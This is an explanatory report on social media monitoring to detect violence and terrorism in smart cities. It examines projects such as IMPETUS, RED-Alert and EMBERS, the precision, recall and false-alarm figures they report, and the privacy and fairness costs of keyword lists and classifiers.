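# Social media monitoring to detect violence and terrorism in smart cities: accuracy, false alarms and privacy costs

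## What these systems collect and what they promise

Social media monitoring is the systematic collection and analysis of posts and accounts, by software or by people, for an authority. Much of it is routine. *Mining Social Media Data for Policing, the Ethical Way*, an article from Data-Smart City Solutions at the Harvard Kennedy School, reports on a 2016 survey by the International Association of Chiefs of Police and the Urban Institute. In that survey, 76 percent of respondents used social media to get tips on crime, 72 percent to follow public sentiment and 70 percent to gather intelligence. A narrower and more ambitious use is to search for early signs of riots, attacks and terrorism.

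The search for signs of violence and terrorism increasingly takes place in smart cities, where authorities combine data from sensors, cameras, phones and online sources to run services and security. The equipment is often first used for routine services. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, describes sensor grids that manage traffic, public transit and pollution and can also be used for policing, crowd control and monitoring public sentiment.

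Phones add crowd-sensed location data. An operator gathers positions and reports from many people's phones, with or without their knowledge, and pools them to show where people are and what is happening. Oslo's emergency preparedness agency began a research project on mobile phone data in 2015 to learn how people behave in the city. The Research Council of Norway's *The city of Oslo uses research to strengthen societal security* reports that the agency came to rely on that knowledge during the pandemic.

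### From a post to a patrol

Suppose a drummer posts the day before a street festival: "Tomorrow we set the square on fire. Six o'clock, bring everyone." The steps that follow come from real systems.

IMPETUS, an EU research project that tried out security technology in Oslo and Padova, included a Social Media Detection tool that collects public messages matching keywords set in advance. An analyst opens a "project" and enters keywords for criminal acts, illegal weapons or hate, together with the names of local politicians or important places. For example, "fire" and the name of the square would match the drummer's post. The software fetches matching messages through the platform's API (the interface it offers to outside programs), or copies them from web pages if there is no API. According to IMPETUS's *Privacy Impact Assessments and Ethical Analysis*, the tool worked on Twitter during the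 city trials and collected each message's text and its author's account number, nickname, name and self-declared location. It fetched at most 150 messages per keyword in each run, so on a busy evening it could miss a matching post.

Next the software has to work out what the words mean. Florea, Potlog and colleagues describe one method in *Complex Project to Develop Real Tools for Identifying and Countering Terrorism*. They designed it for RED-Alert, an EU project for police forces that began in 2017. Their software identifies the language, including mixtures such as Spanglish, and its register. It then estimates the topic and the author's background by comparing the text with documents that people have already labelled, and uses the neighbouring words to choose between possible meanings. In the drummer's case, the interpretation depends heavily on whether "set on fire" appears near words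 about music or words about the police.

A post can name a square and a profile can name a city without showing where the user is, so some systems also use data about the place itself. In Padova, another IMPETUS tool received counts of pedestrians and vehicles entering and leaving parts of the city centre. In Oslo, it received the live positions of public transport vehicles.

A model then turns the collected data into a score. If the score passes a threshold, the system issues an alert, a notice that a post, person, place or time deserves attention. Someone has to choose that threshold, and in the RED-Alert design the users set the conditions that trigger alerts. A lower threshold catches more real threats but also produces more false alarms.

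A person should now read the alert, and it matters whether that person knows the post's language. Kroll (2019), a risk consultancy, recounts that police arrested an innocent man on suspicion of terrorism after software mistranslated "good morning" as "attack them" and no native speaker read the post.

Police action can range from looking at the account to making an arrest. During a 2015 surfing contest in Huntington Beach, California, police used Geofeedia software to monitor posts made near parking garages for words like "gun", "fight" and "shoot". The city sent patrol officers to investigate the results. Data-Smart City Solutions calls the effort relatively successful but does not report how many incidents the officers found or missed.

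### Three uses under one name

Officials and vendors use the same vocabulary for three different jobs. The first is following an incident that has already begun, such as a flood or a riot, by reading posts to learn where it is and who needs help. EmerGent, an EU project on emergencies, worked on this problem, and CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* describes social media in that setting as an unstructured and unvalidated record of what citizens experience in real time. The second is forecasting events in an area, as the American system EMBERS did for civil unrest in Latin America. The third is singling out a person as dangerous.

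Only forecasting and singling out are early detection. Software that quickly shows a riot in progress is valuable to an ambulance crew, but this doesn't mean it could have predicted the riot. Project descriptions make it easy to confuse the two. According to CORDIS, SUPER, another EU project, proposed a single approach that would work before, during and after events.

When a system misjudges a person, that person comes under suspicion, sometimes on thin grounds, whereas a wrong forecast sends officers where they aren't needed. *Multi-view Learning for the Identification of Risky Users in Dynamic Social Networks* (2025) presents T-SAIRUS, a tool that looks for "risky users" by combining what people write, whom they interact with and how far they are from other users, across successive snapshots of the network. The rationale for including distance is that people who live close together share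 events and culture and are more likely to meet, which means a user can look riskier because of their neighbours. The tool's predecessor, SAIRUS, is listed among the IMPETUS publications in CORDIS's *Intelligent Management of Processes, Ethics and Technology for Urban Safety*, so a project about public spaces also produced research on ranking individuals.

### The four outcomes of an alert system

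Every case a system examines ends in a correct alarm, a false alarm, a missed threat, or a correct decision not to raise an alarm. A case may be a post, an account, or a district on a given day, and an error figure means little unless the seller specifies which.

| | The threat is real | The case is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The system issues an alert | True positive: police learn of a planned attack | False positive: police visit the drummer |
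| The system issues no alert | False negative: an attack comes without warning | True negative: nobody looks, and nothing happens |

Recall is the share of real threats that the system flags, or true positives divided by the total in the left-hand column. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, or true positives divided by the total in the upper row. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags, or false positives divided by the total in the right-hand column. The base rate is the share of all cases examined that are real threats, so it describes the material more than the software.

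People easily confuse precision with the false-positive rate, which makes the system look better than it is. Software can flag a tiny fraction of the harmless posts it scans and still be wrong in most of its alerts, because harmless posts far outnumber real threats.

In daily use, control room operators see only the upper row. They can count the alerts they rejected, but nobody reviews the posts that produced no alert, so recall remains unknown until someone tests the system on cases with known answers. Even the count of rejected alerts depends on local practice. In IMPETUS, a false positive from the firearm detector was an image that the operator marked as no cause for alarm, while for one of the cybersecurity tools it was any alert that the operator found irrelevant. Two tools with the same number of false positives might therefore have made very different mistakes.

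### IMPETUS in Oslo and Padova

IMPETUS stands for Intelligent Management of Processes, Ethics and Technology for Urban Safety. The project ran for 30 months from September 2020, with a budget of eight million euros and 17 partners from 11 countries, according to IMPETUS. Besides the Social Media Detection tool, it included a firearm detector for camera feeds, an airborne bacteria detector, the anomaly detector that received the street counts and transport positions, an evacuation planner, two cybersecurity tools and a headband that measured the stress of control-room staff.

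Most of the tools pushed their results through a message broker, software that passes data between programs, into one database and one dashboard, as IMPETUS explains. An alert about a post could therefore appear on the same platform as an alert about a gun. The two are not equally easy to check. The firearm detector sent the operator a still image, a location and a five-second video, and once the operator confirmed the emergency, the platform passed the alert automatically to officers in the field. An operator with a suspicious post has a text, a score and an explanation of the score, and must still guess what the author meant. The volume is a problem in itself: IMPETUS's *Leverage for Improved Performance of the SOC as a Whole* warns that the added information may overwhelm operators, and asks for training, clear responsibilities and an awareness of bias before anyone acts on the output.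 (SOC is short for security operations centre, the control room.)

Descriptions of the tool's purpose vary. Insikt Intelligence, the Barcelona company behind it, promises city officials help to "neutralise and prevent terror, hate crime and threats" in its profile, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *INSIKT INTELLIGENCE*. The project's own ethical review, in IMPETUS's *Experiences and Lessons Learnt*, says the tool does not help to prevent actual violent crimes such as a shooting. It gathers large amounts of data to identify networks of people and connections between messages about the same topic, place or person. Yet IMPETUS's *Impact on Basic Security Operations Center (SOC) Processes* credits it with intelligence on "upcoming, unwanted events" in public spaces. The two IMPETUS accounts, which both claim much less than the company does, can both be true if the tool helps staff plan for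 a protest some days ahead but offers no help in the minutes before a shooting.

The partners tested the technology in three increasingly complex sets of exercises. All followed the same scenario, a terrorist attack during a protest in a public space, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. The City of Oslo's *IMPETUS* reports that more than 200 people took part in the live exercise at Oslo's City Hall and almost 100 more watched from the roof. Volunteers carried weapons past the cameras, and the organisers released harmless bacteria. The participants in the evacuation knew that the emergency was simulated.

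Exercises like these can show whether the tools run, whether alerts arrive on the right screen and what the staff think of them. The partners collected feedback from end-users and outside guests. I'MTech, the magazine of one of the research partners, reports that researchers also used the simulations to check what data each tool gathered and whether the tool met legal requirements, and concluded that all of them did.

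Neither the Commission's summary nor Oslo's account gives the recall, precision or false-positive rate of the Social Media Detection tool. A scripted attack is a poor way to measure them because the organisers knew that an attack was coming and what kind it would be. To estimate the false-positive rate, a tester would have to run the tool over weeks of ordinary posts and check every alert. To estimate recall, the tester would need many real threats, including some from people who avoided the expected keywords.

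The project's documents acknowledge that much remained unresolved. A draft IMPETUS guide for city executives says that measuring a city's preparedness exactly is almost impossible and that results mostly depend on the subjective judgement of qualified people. IMPETUS's *Transformative Effects on Basic SOC Processes* expects changes in control-room work to appear "through experience and practical use", after the trials. Oslo's emergency agency names the practitioners' guide as its key result. That guide offers useful advice on ethics, privacy, cybersecurity and working practice, but tells a buyer little about whether the detector works.

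### Who buys, who sells, and the case for buying

Cities are only one kind of customer. RED-Alert's police partners included Spain's Guardia Civil, the Israel National Police and the counter-terrorism command of London's Metropolitan Police. Immigration authorities, including US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), also buy monitoring, and AlertMedia markets social media intelligence to corporate security teams.

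Companies selling these systems in 2026 include specialists in open-source investigation, which uses publicly available material. ShadowDragon's *Social media threat monitoring* advertises one product that watches for shifts in sentiment, rapid follower growth and high-risk keywords, and another that maps a person's identities and associates. Threat-intelligence firms such as Recorded Future market their products to security control rooms. Data brokers sell phone locations, and IMPETUS cites newspaper reports that US military agencies and the Department of Homeland Security bought such data without going through a judge. The EU funded CREST, a police platform that combines data from social media, surveillance cameras, drones and connected devices, according to its *Data Protection Notice for the processing of personal data*. The EU also paid for trials of Insikt's software at four European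 police agencies, and the project description at CORDIS promises "highly accurate, multilingual and real-time detection capabilities".

All these sellers depend on data access that the social media platforms control. After civil-liberties groups revealed that police were tracking protest hashtags, Facebook, Twitter and Instagram ended Geofeedia's and two competitors' access to their back-end data.

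Florea and colleagues argue that messages with valuable information about terrorism go ignored because police cannot process so much material. They weigh this against what an attack takes from its victims, beginning with the right to life, and cite Europol's count of 142 failed, foiled and completed attacks in 2016. Jennifer Woodard, Insikt's founder and chief executive, told CORDIS that radicalised accounts kept multiplying despite the platforms' countermeasures, and that investigators lacked tools with artificial intelligence and real-time analysis to find them. For cities, IMPETUS describes expanding the "ears" and "eyes" of the city so that staff notice trouble early and keep it from escalating. Recorded Future's *Threat Intelligence 101* also lists faster response during incidents and the protection of staff, customers and property as benefits.

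Some proponents also argue that these systems make policing fairer. Police have to decide where to send a limited number of officers, and Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, told Data-Smart City Solutions that data are a better guide than officers' instincts. He supported using data only if the correlations make sense and have been tested on a large scale and with some independence.

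## Choosing what the system should detect

A city that wants early warning of "violence" is asking for forecasts of events that have little in common, such as a trade union march called for Saturday, a riot after a police shooting, next month's burglaries in one district and an attack by one man. These events differ in how often they happen, which determines how many past cases the software can learn from, and in whether the people involved leave public traces beforehand.

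Protests are common, and their organisers want publicity. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports hundreds of civil unrest events a month in the ten Latin American countries that EMBERS covered. For a large demonstration, thousands of people also have to know the date and place. *Predicting Crowd Behavior with Big Public Data* (Kallus, 2014) describes a protest in Beirut in June 2013. Twitter users were sharing its day, hour and place four days before it happened. The protest turned violent and one demonstrator died.

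Crime is even more frequent than protests, but criminals seldom announce it. *Predicting crime using Twitter and kernel density estimation* (Gerber, 2014) reports that Chicago police documented 12,498 thefts and 68 homicides in the first three months of 2013. Thieves tend to strike near the scenes of earlier thefts, so old records help predict new ones. Riots are much rarer and may start from an unplanned incident, but people post about them in great numbers once they have begun. Attacks by individuals are the rarest of the four, and the attacker has good reason to keep quiet. Europol counted 142 attacks and plots in all of 2016, fewer than the protests EMBERS had to forecast in an ordinary month.

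### How EMBERS forecast protests

EMBERS is now old, but few forecasting systems have been tested as rigorously. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded it through a programme that ran from April 2012 to April 2015. From November 2012, the system sent about 40 alerts a day, around the clock. Each alert forecast a protest's date and city, who would protest and why, and whether it would be violent, and gave a probability.

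In *'Beating the News' with EMBERS*, Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues describe the five models that produced these alerts. The planned-protest model searched news, blogs, tweets and Facebook event pages for sentences containing both a phrase such as "plan to strike" and a future date. It ignored tweets with fewer than 20 retweets. A volume-based model estimated the probability of unrest in a country from exchange rates, use of the anonymity network Tor, figures from two databases of political events, and daily counts of protest words in tweets and news.

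Two more models used only Twitter data. Dynamic query expansion started from a few words such as "protest", collected the tweets that contained them, added the words that stood out in those tweets and repeated the search until the list stopped changing. EMBERS used this method to detect the 2014 Venezuelan protests over a shortage of toilet paper, a term that a fixed keyword list would not have included. The cascades model measured how far a topic spread from users to their followers within a short time and used the result to forecast the next day's events.

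The fifth model, the baseline, used no posts. It found combinations of place, reason, group and weekday that had come up at least twice in the past three months, and forecast that they would recur. A final program merged duplicate alerts, filled in missing details and suppressed alerts that seemed likely to score badly.

MITRE, an independent evaluator, compiled the record used to score EMBERS's alerts. Its analysts read the leading newspapers of the ten countries and produced a monthly list of protests, the Gold Standard Report. EMBERS emailed its alerts as it made them, and the date of the email counted as the date of the forecast, so nobody could improve a forecast afterwards. Most research in this field instead tests software on events that are already over. One weakness of the record is that a correct alert counted as a false alarm if no newspaper covered the protest. *A Survey on Societal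 Event Forecasting with Deep Learning* (Deng and Ning, 2021) also lists the record as closed, which means outsiders cannot rescore the alerts under their own rules.

Muthiah and colleagues report these results, set against IARPA's final targets:

| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Target for month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
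| Mean lead time | 3.89 days | 7.54 days | 9.76 days | 7 days |
| Mean quality score, out of 4 | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

By month 36 the system had beaten its targets for precision and lead time and narrowly missed its other two targets. Between months 12 and 24, precision rose while recall fell. The team could adjust this trade-off with the suppression program. For the programme as a whole, IARPA's *Open Source Indicators (OSI)* reports an average lead time of eight days for civil unrest.

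### What counts as a correct forecast

The 87 percent precision in that table is the share of alerts that a program paired with a protest. An official will probably take it to mean that 87 percent of the alerts were right, nearly ten days ahead, but that depends on the rules for pairing. Under the basic rules in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' account, an alert could be paired with a protest if both were in the same country, the predicted and actual dates were within seven days of each other, and EMBERS sent the alert before the first newspaper report. An optional stricter rule required the two places to be within 300 kilometres. The program chose the pairs that gave the highest total quality score.

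Lead time is the time from the alert to the newspaper report, not to the protest itself. An alert sent the morning after a protest, but a day before the papers covered it, would have had a lead time of one day.

Muthiah and colleagues work through one pairing. On 3 March 2013 EMBERS forecast a non-violent protest over employment and wages by people in education, in the Brazilian city of Curitiba on 10 March. MITRE's record contained a non-violent protest over housing, also by people in education, in the town of Matinhos on 8 March. The score has four parts, each worth up to one point:

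- **Group:** 1.00, because education was correct.
- **Type of event:** 0.66, because there was unrest and it was non-violent, but the reason was wrong.
- **Date:** 1 − 2/7 = 0.71, because the forecast was two days out.
- **Place:** 1 − 84.5/300 = 0.72, because the two places are 84.5 kilometres apart.

The total is 3.09 out of 4, with a lead time of six days because the newspaper report appeared on 9 March.

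This forecast is decent for an analyst in Washington who follows unrest in southern Brazil, but close to useless for a police commander in Curitiba. Officers would have turned out on 10 March for a protest that had happened two days earlier, in another town and over a different issue, and Matinhos would have had no warning. The scoring of violence should worry a city even more, because whether a protest turns violent accounts for a third of one point. A system that got this wrong every time could still score 3.67.

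Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared EMBERS with a much simpler forecast that only projected forward the rate of events over the previous three months. From September to December 2013, with distance measured in kilometres, the simpler forecast's average scores ranged from 2.84 to 3.0, and those of EMBERS from 3.3 to 3.44. Muthiah and colleagues add that EMBERS produced almost twice as many perfect scores in 2013. But the Curitiba forecast scored 3.09, hardly better than the simpler forecast's average, though the comparison is rough because the example uses a slightly different location formula.

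In one month's results across the ten countries, the baseline model averaged 3.0 for quality, and none of the four models that read posts or news scored higher. All five together scored 3.11. Combining them mainly improved recall, because each model issued only a limited set of alerts.

Researchers in this field commonly match forecasts to events that fit them only loosely. *Event Prediction in the Big Data Era* (Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a forecast of a workers' strike in one Mexican town, which counts as a match for a protest by the general population in another town on the same day. Researchers do this because forecasts almost never get every detail right and they want to give credit for coming close. A city has different needs and should set its own rules before a trial. A match should require the right city and either the right day or the day after, and violence should be scored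 separately.

### Announced protests and sudden ones

In June 2013 public transport fares in Brazil rose from 3 reais to 3.20, and the protests that followed grew until millions of people had taken part. Ramakrishnan and colleagues present EMBERS's handling of the protests as a success. Two years later Muthiah and colleagues were more exact, and listed the start of the protests among the events the system failed to foresee. Once the protests had begun, EMBERS followed their growth well, including their spread from city to city.

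About 68 percent of the alerts in that period came from the planned-protest model. Once Brazilians were organising through Facebook, Twitter and the press, EMBERS could collect their announcements. It issued an alert the day before the 27 June football semi-final in Fortaleza, where some 5,000 protesters clashed with police near the stadium. Such a warning has practical value, but by then most of the protests were taking place in the tournament's host cities, so local police already had reason to expect trouble.

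Muthiah and colleagues explain the pattern by whether an event's cause and timing are known in advance. Both are known for a planned protest. The grievance behind a spontaneous protest may be years old, but nobody knows what will set it off. The hard part is telling a trigger from similar incidents that trigger nothing, since many cities raise bus fares without an uprising. The researchers also describe "black swan" events, such as the rise of the Islamic State, whose beginnings they think may be impossible to forecast.

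Two other misses arose partly because the system failed to recognise dates. In early 2015 the team switched to a new date-recognition program and translated its Spanish rules into Portuguese. The program failed to recognise phrases such as "in fourteen days", so the planned-protest model lost many of its dates and EMBERS badly underestimated the Brazilian protests that March. In Mexico, EMBERS predicted a nationwide event on 1 December 2014 but not the protests in individual cities, partly because Twitter users wrote the date as "#1Dmx". Current language models should interpret both expressions easily, so a modern EMBERS would probably miss fewer announced protests, but this would help much less with unannounced uprisings.

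The team did test the system on unusual events. For each month, they used the previous three months to estimate how many protests of each kind to expect, then selected the cases that exceeded the estimate by more than five standard deviations. This identified thirteen national surges, including Brazil in June and July 2013, and EMBERS caught far more of the protests in them than the simple comparison model did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison model relied only on the previous three months and was bound to do badly on events chosen for departing from them. The figures also cover whole months, so a system could miss the opening days of a surge and still do well on the following weeks, as happened in Brazil. EMBERS adapted quickly to surges, which is useful, but the test does not establish that it foresaw them.

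Removing Twitter and Facebook data from EMBERS lowered recall by 33 percent but raised precision by 79 percent, lead time by 30 percent and quality by about 8 percent. Removing news and blogs instead cut lead time by 55 percent, quality by 16 percent and recall by 14 percent, while precision rose by 35 percent. (Precision cannot exceed 1, so a 79 percent rise means the full system started at 0.56 or less in this test. Its settings must have been much less precise than those behind the 0.87.) Posts helped EMBERS find more protests but also caused many of its false alarms, and the early notice came mostly from news and blogs. A city that mainly wants notice of announced demonstrations could therefore get much of it without collecting residents' posts, if it accepts that it will miss some.

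Kallus used Recorded Future's data, drawn from more than 300,000 online sources, to study 18 countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. He tried to forecast three-day periods in which news coverage of protest in a country would be unusually heavy. About 6 percent of periods qualified. His model flagged 75.5 percent of them, against 27 percent for a simple rule that the coming days will be like today. The model also flagged about 31 percent of ordinary periods, against 6 percent for the rule, and because ordinary periods were far more common, most of its alerts would have been false.

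His best example again involves a well-known date. From 6 June 2013, the model forecast large protests in Egypt around 30 June, the anniversary of President Morsi taking office, and the protests took place. People were already publicly discussing demonstrations, and the US Secretary of State had called for them to be peaceful.

### The English riots of 2011

A riot that has already started is much easier to detect. In *Can we predict a riot?*, Alsaedi, Burnap and Rana (2017) built software that separates tweets about events from other tweets, groups similar ones together and picks out a summary for each group. They trained the first step on hand-labelled tweets from the Middle East and ran the system on tweets from August 2011, when riots spread from Tottenham across London and to other English cities. They used a report by London's Metropolitan Police as the record of what really happened.

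| Incident type | In the police record | Found by the system | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 311 | 214 | 75% | 69% |
| Protest | 187 | 143 | 78% | 76% |
| Stabbing | 5 | 4 | 64% | 80% |
| Shooting | 4 | 3 | 57% | 75% |

Three earlier methods had lower precision on every type, and none had higher recall. The figures for fires and protests are based on a fair number of cases, but there were few shootings or stabbings. One more missed shooting would have reduced recall for shootings from 75 to 50 percent.

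The study is best known for its timeline of Enfield, in north London, on 7 August. The software detected 14 of 16 incidents before the police recorded them, and the average lead was 23 minutes. The police recorded each of the other two ten minutes before the software detected it. The system picked up a tweet about a fire and a smashed shop at 15:37, 72 minutes before the first caller reported disorder to the police at 16:49, although Cardiff University's press release, *Detecting riots with Twitter*, gives the lead as 83 minutes.

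An hour's lead would help a dispatcher during a riot, but it is measured against the police log, and the shop window had already been broken. Two rumours come closest to a forecast. A tweet at 13:02 named Enfield as that night's target, four minutes before the police had similar intelligence from their own sources. Another, at 13:19, gave four o'clock as the starting time, almost an hour before the police had that information. Both came the day after the rioting in Tottenham, when more was to be expected. Nothing in the study suggests that the software could have warned of the Tottenham riot, which followed a peaceful march to a police station after officers had shot Mark Duggan.

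Some of the pairings are also generous. A tweet about police horse vans in a supermarket car park counts as detecting an attempt to break into the supermarket. The researchers acknowledge the problem of false rumours but leave it for later work, although an operator would have had to decide that night which rumours to believe. They answer the question in their title cautiously, saying the results "do not necessarily enable us to 'predict a riot'".

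### Crime and hate crime by district

Hot-spot maps are a strong baseline for forecasts of crime levels. To draw one, an analyst spreads each recent crime over the area around it and adds up the results, so that places with many crimes stand out. Gerber asked whether tweets could improve on such maps in Chicago, using 60,876 crime records and about 1.5 million tweets with exact locations, all from January to March 2013.

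He divided the city into squares one kilometre wide and pooled a month of tweets from each. A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, then estimated each topic's share of the text in each square. Around O'Hare airport, the leading topic included "flight", "gate" and "delayed". A regression combined these shares with the hot-spot value to estimate the probability of crime at every point in the city the next day.

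Gerber scored each forecast by ranking parts of the city from most to least dangerous and checking how many of the next day's crimes fell in the top 1 percent of the area, the top 2 percent and so on. The summary score is 1 at best and about 0.5 if the ranking is random. He chose the settings using February's crimes and tested them on March's.

| Crime type (cases in the test) | Hot-spot map alone | With tweets |
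|---|---|---|
| Theft (4,776) | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Battery (4,355) | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Criminal damage (2,255) | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Public peace violation (254) | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Arson (33) | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Kidnapping (19) | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Homicide (16) | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Intimidation (9) | 0.66 | 0.48 |

Tweets improved the forecast for 19 of 25 crime types. For common crimes the gain was modest but based on thousands of cases. The results were worst for arson, kidnapping and intimidation, which are among the offences closest to what a city fears from violent groups. These crimes are rare and their figures are noisy. The largest gain, for stalking, is also uncertain because it was based on 11 cases.

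In Gerber's model, tweets about the Bulls and the Blackhawks, who play at the United Center, raised the forecast for criminal damage, and tweets about the aquarium and the planetarium lowered the one for theft. A month of pooled tweets shows what kind of place a square is. Gerber did not model changes over time or look for people announcing crimes. A planner with a good map of arenas, museums and bars might get some of the same benefit without reading anyone's posts.

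*Hate in the Machine* (Williams, Burnap and colleagues, 2019) combined police records, census data and tweets from London over eight months. It found that anti-Black and anti-Muslim posts were associated in time and place with racially or religiously aggravated crime on the streets. Both peak after terror attacks and political votes, so a single event could make them appear linked. The study therefore looks for an association that holds apart from such events. If it does hold, a rise in hateful posts could be a reason to give a district more attention and its residents more support. The association doesn't show that the people who post are the people who attack, or how much the posts would add to what police already know about where such crimes have happened.

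### Forecasting since language models

Past events still play a large role in recent forecasting work, although software now reads text far better than it did when EMBERS was running. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) used two standard machine-learning models to forecast protest activity one day ahead during the uprising, based on the days before. Both did this well, and the best predictor of escalation was the recent history of visible state brutality.

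*From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026), which concerns roadblocks in Bolivia, describes current systems as using statistical models to capture the regular part of the pattern and language processing to handle the rest. It also cites work by Hlatshwayo and Redl, who tried to predict unrest a year ahead from hundreds of social and economic indicators. The most reliable predictors were earlier unrest, food prices and the spread of mobile phones.

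Language models can also produce the forecast directly. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) compares models that use only their training with models that also receive retrieved information. The difference matters to a buyer because a model's training data may cover a country's violent history but not this week's events.

None of this is evidence that reading posts, with or without a language model, gives a better forecast than past events alone, so a city should treat that claim as unproven. A seller who makes the claim can test it as Gerber did, by running the forecast for the same area and period with and without the posts.

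### Why a forecast for a crowd cannot name an attacker

The successes above depend on frequent events and a record of past ones, which are usually missing when the target is one person. EMBERS could learn from hundreds of protests a month, and its developers chose Latin America partly because it had so many. Similarly, last month's thefts in a place help predict next month's. Most people who carry out a terrorist attack have no earlier attack on record that could be used to predict it.

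Individual errors also matter less when a system analyses many posts. If a program counts protest words in a million tweets and misreads a thousand of them, the total hardly changes, but if it assesses one man from six posts, misreading one may decide the result. EMBERS reduced the effect of stray messages by ignoring tweets that few people had passed on. That is sensible when the aim is to find a crowd, but a lone attacker's only warning might be a message that nobody retweets.

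A forecast that is two days and 84.5 kilometres out can still be of some use, but if the software names the attacker's cousin, or another member of the same online group, the police have the wrong person and the attacker remains free. An association across districts doesn't identify the attacker either. Even if hate crime rises where hateful posts rise, nearly everyone who lives there, and probably nearly everyone who posts, will commit no such crime. Tools such as T-SAIRUS judge individuals by their group in this way when they treat closeness to other users as a sign of risk.

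The records are also one-sided. Deng and Ning list a public database of terrorist attacks worldwide that goes back to 1970. Training software to predict who will attack would also require records of people who posted the same things and had the same friends but never hurt anyone. These people are far more numerous, and they leave no event to enter in a database.

Kallus was optimistic about predicting crowd behavior but conceded that it may be infeasible to predict an action that one person plans in secret. Some attackers do write about their plans beforehand, and software could detect those posts if it can tell a real plan from posts like the drummer's.

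## Recognising threats in posts

Developers try to separate real threats from harmless posts using keyword lists, classifiers trained on labelled examples, and large language models given a written definition. Each method requires someone to decide first what counts as a threat.

### What counts as a threat

In a threat, the author says that he or others will use physical force against a person or group, or urges others to use it. For *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025) labelled 30,000 posts from Reddit, the right-wing network Parler and a forum for "incels", a misogynistic online movement. They based their criteria on the World Health Organization's definition of violence. To be labelled violent, a post had to threaten or use physical force, and some kind of harm had to be highly likely. Psychological harm counted, so "I am going to kill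 you" was a threat even if the author could never reach the victim. An ordinary user's call for one country to invade another was not a threat, because the user had no power to order an invasion.

This definition suits platforms deciding which posts to remove. Police also need to know whether the author intends to carry out the threat and could do so, and courts apply their own legal tests.

Several other kinds of post use the same words as threats. An insult degrades someone without threatening force. Hate speech attacks people for a characteristic such as race or religion, and only some of it contains a threat. A post can support a cause, even a violent one, without threatening anyone. News reports describe violence by others, lyrics and jokes use violent language for effect, and a grieving person may write about a relative who has just been killed.

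Here are six invented posts:

| Post | What it is | What would settle it | Does the software have that? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring that guitar to my wedding and I will kill you" | Joke | The two are old friends and talk like this | Only if it collects their earlier exchanges |
| "Two people shot dead at the station, gunman still inside" | News | A shooting is under way | Yes, if it can check news or police logs |
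| "No mercy tonight, we shoot on sight" | Lyrics | The line comes from a song | Probably for a famous song, rarely for a local rapper's |
| "They killed my brother on Friday and I can't breathe" | Grief | The brother's death, and what the author says next | Partly, if other people post about the death |
| "Someone should burn the town hall with the council inside" | Call for violence | Whether the author writes this after every tax rise | Only if it collects older posts |
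| "Your daughter looks lovely in that red coat" | Threat | The recipient has reported the author for stalking | Only if police connect it to the case file |

In every row, the answer depends on information outside the post. Collecting more context would help, but it also means collecting more private information about people. *Towards Fully Integrated Real-time Detection Framework for Online Contents Analysis*, by Naqvi, Williams and colleagues, reports that RED-Alert, the EU police project, downloaded only the date and text of each post for its text analysis, leaving out the username and location. This protects innocent people, but it also removes information an analyst would need to recognise that two old friends are joking.

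### Keyword lists

A keyword list, like the one IMPETUS used to collect posts, lets anyone see why a post matched, and staff can add a new slang term in a minute. On the six posts above, a list containing "kill", "shoot", "shot" and "burn" in all their forms would flag the first five and miss the sixth, which is the stalker's. Even if the call to burn the town hall is serious, only one of the five alerts would be right.

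Some words are much better clues than others. De Smedt, De Pauw and Van Ostaeyen (2018), in *Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech*, compared tweets from jihadist accounts with tweets by journalists, imams and random users. A tweet containing "kuffar" (unbelievers) had a 98 percent probability of coming from the jihadist group, compared with 81 percent for "lion", a term of praise for a brave fighter, and 67 percent for "kill". But about half the tweets in the collection came from jihadist accounts. The percentages would be far lower in a city's ordinary posts, where such accounts are much rarer.

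Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested a list of offensive words on sentences that experts had written or checked. Some were harmless but resembled hate speech, such as a post that quotes a slur in order to condemn it. Others were hateful but contained no slur, swear word or explicit insult. In English, the list flagged 53 percent of the harmless sentences and missed 61 percent of the hateful ones. Keeping very common words on the list reduced misses to 46 percent but raised false alarms to 70 percent. The test covers hate speech, not threats. Its harmless sentences are also deliberately difficult, so a city would see a lower rate of false alarms on everyday posts.

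### Classifiers trained on examples

A classifier learns from posts that people have already sorted. De Smedt and colleagues' system, for example, cut each tweet into overlapping three-letter pieces. "Kuffar" became "kuf", "uff", "ffa" and "far", so the alternative spelling "kufr" still partly matched. An algorithm then found which combinations of pieces best separated 45,000 jihadist tweets from 45,000 others. The finished model could sort new tweets, with precision and recall both at 82 percent.

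Those figures come from a test in which half of the tweets were hateful, and De Smedt and colleagues warn that in real use there may be thousands of harmless tweets for each hateful one. They also tested the system on 50 jihadist manifestos mixed with 450 Wikipedia articles. It flagged 40 of the manifestos and cleared 390 of the articles, which they report as 86 percent accuracy. But it flagged the other 60 articles, so 60 of its 100 alerts were false. It also flagged about 7 percent of *Alice in Wonderland*.

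Many errors come from the examples used to train the software. De Smedt and colleagues chose accounts by hand and then collected their tweets automatically. The tweets from one account included "No problem akhil fadil", a polite reply to a friend. If messages like this stay in the training data, the software partly learns how a certain group of people write, regardless of subject.

Keyword lists often determine which examples a classifier learns from. Bouma, Rajadell and colleagues (2012), in *On the early detection of threats in the real world*, built an early-warning system for Dutch tweets. They took about 3,300 examples from a website that collected death threats, and deleted the Dutch word for "death threat" so that the classifier could not rely on it. For protests, they gathered examples with a list that included the Dutch words for "against", "run", "flag" and "annoying". A classifier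 trained on those tweets will tend to confuse protesters with people who are only irritated.

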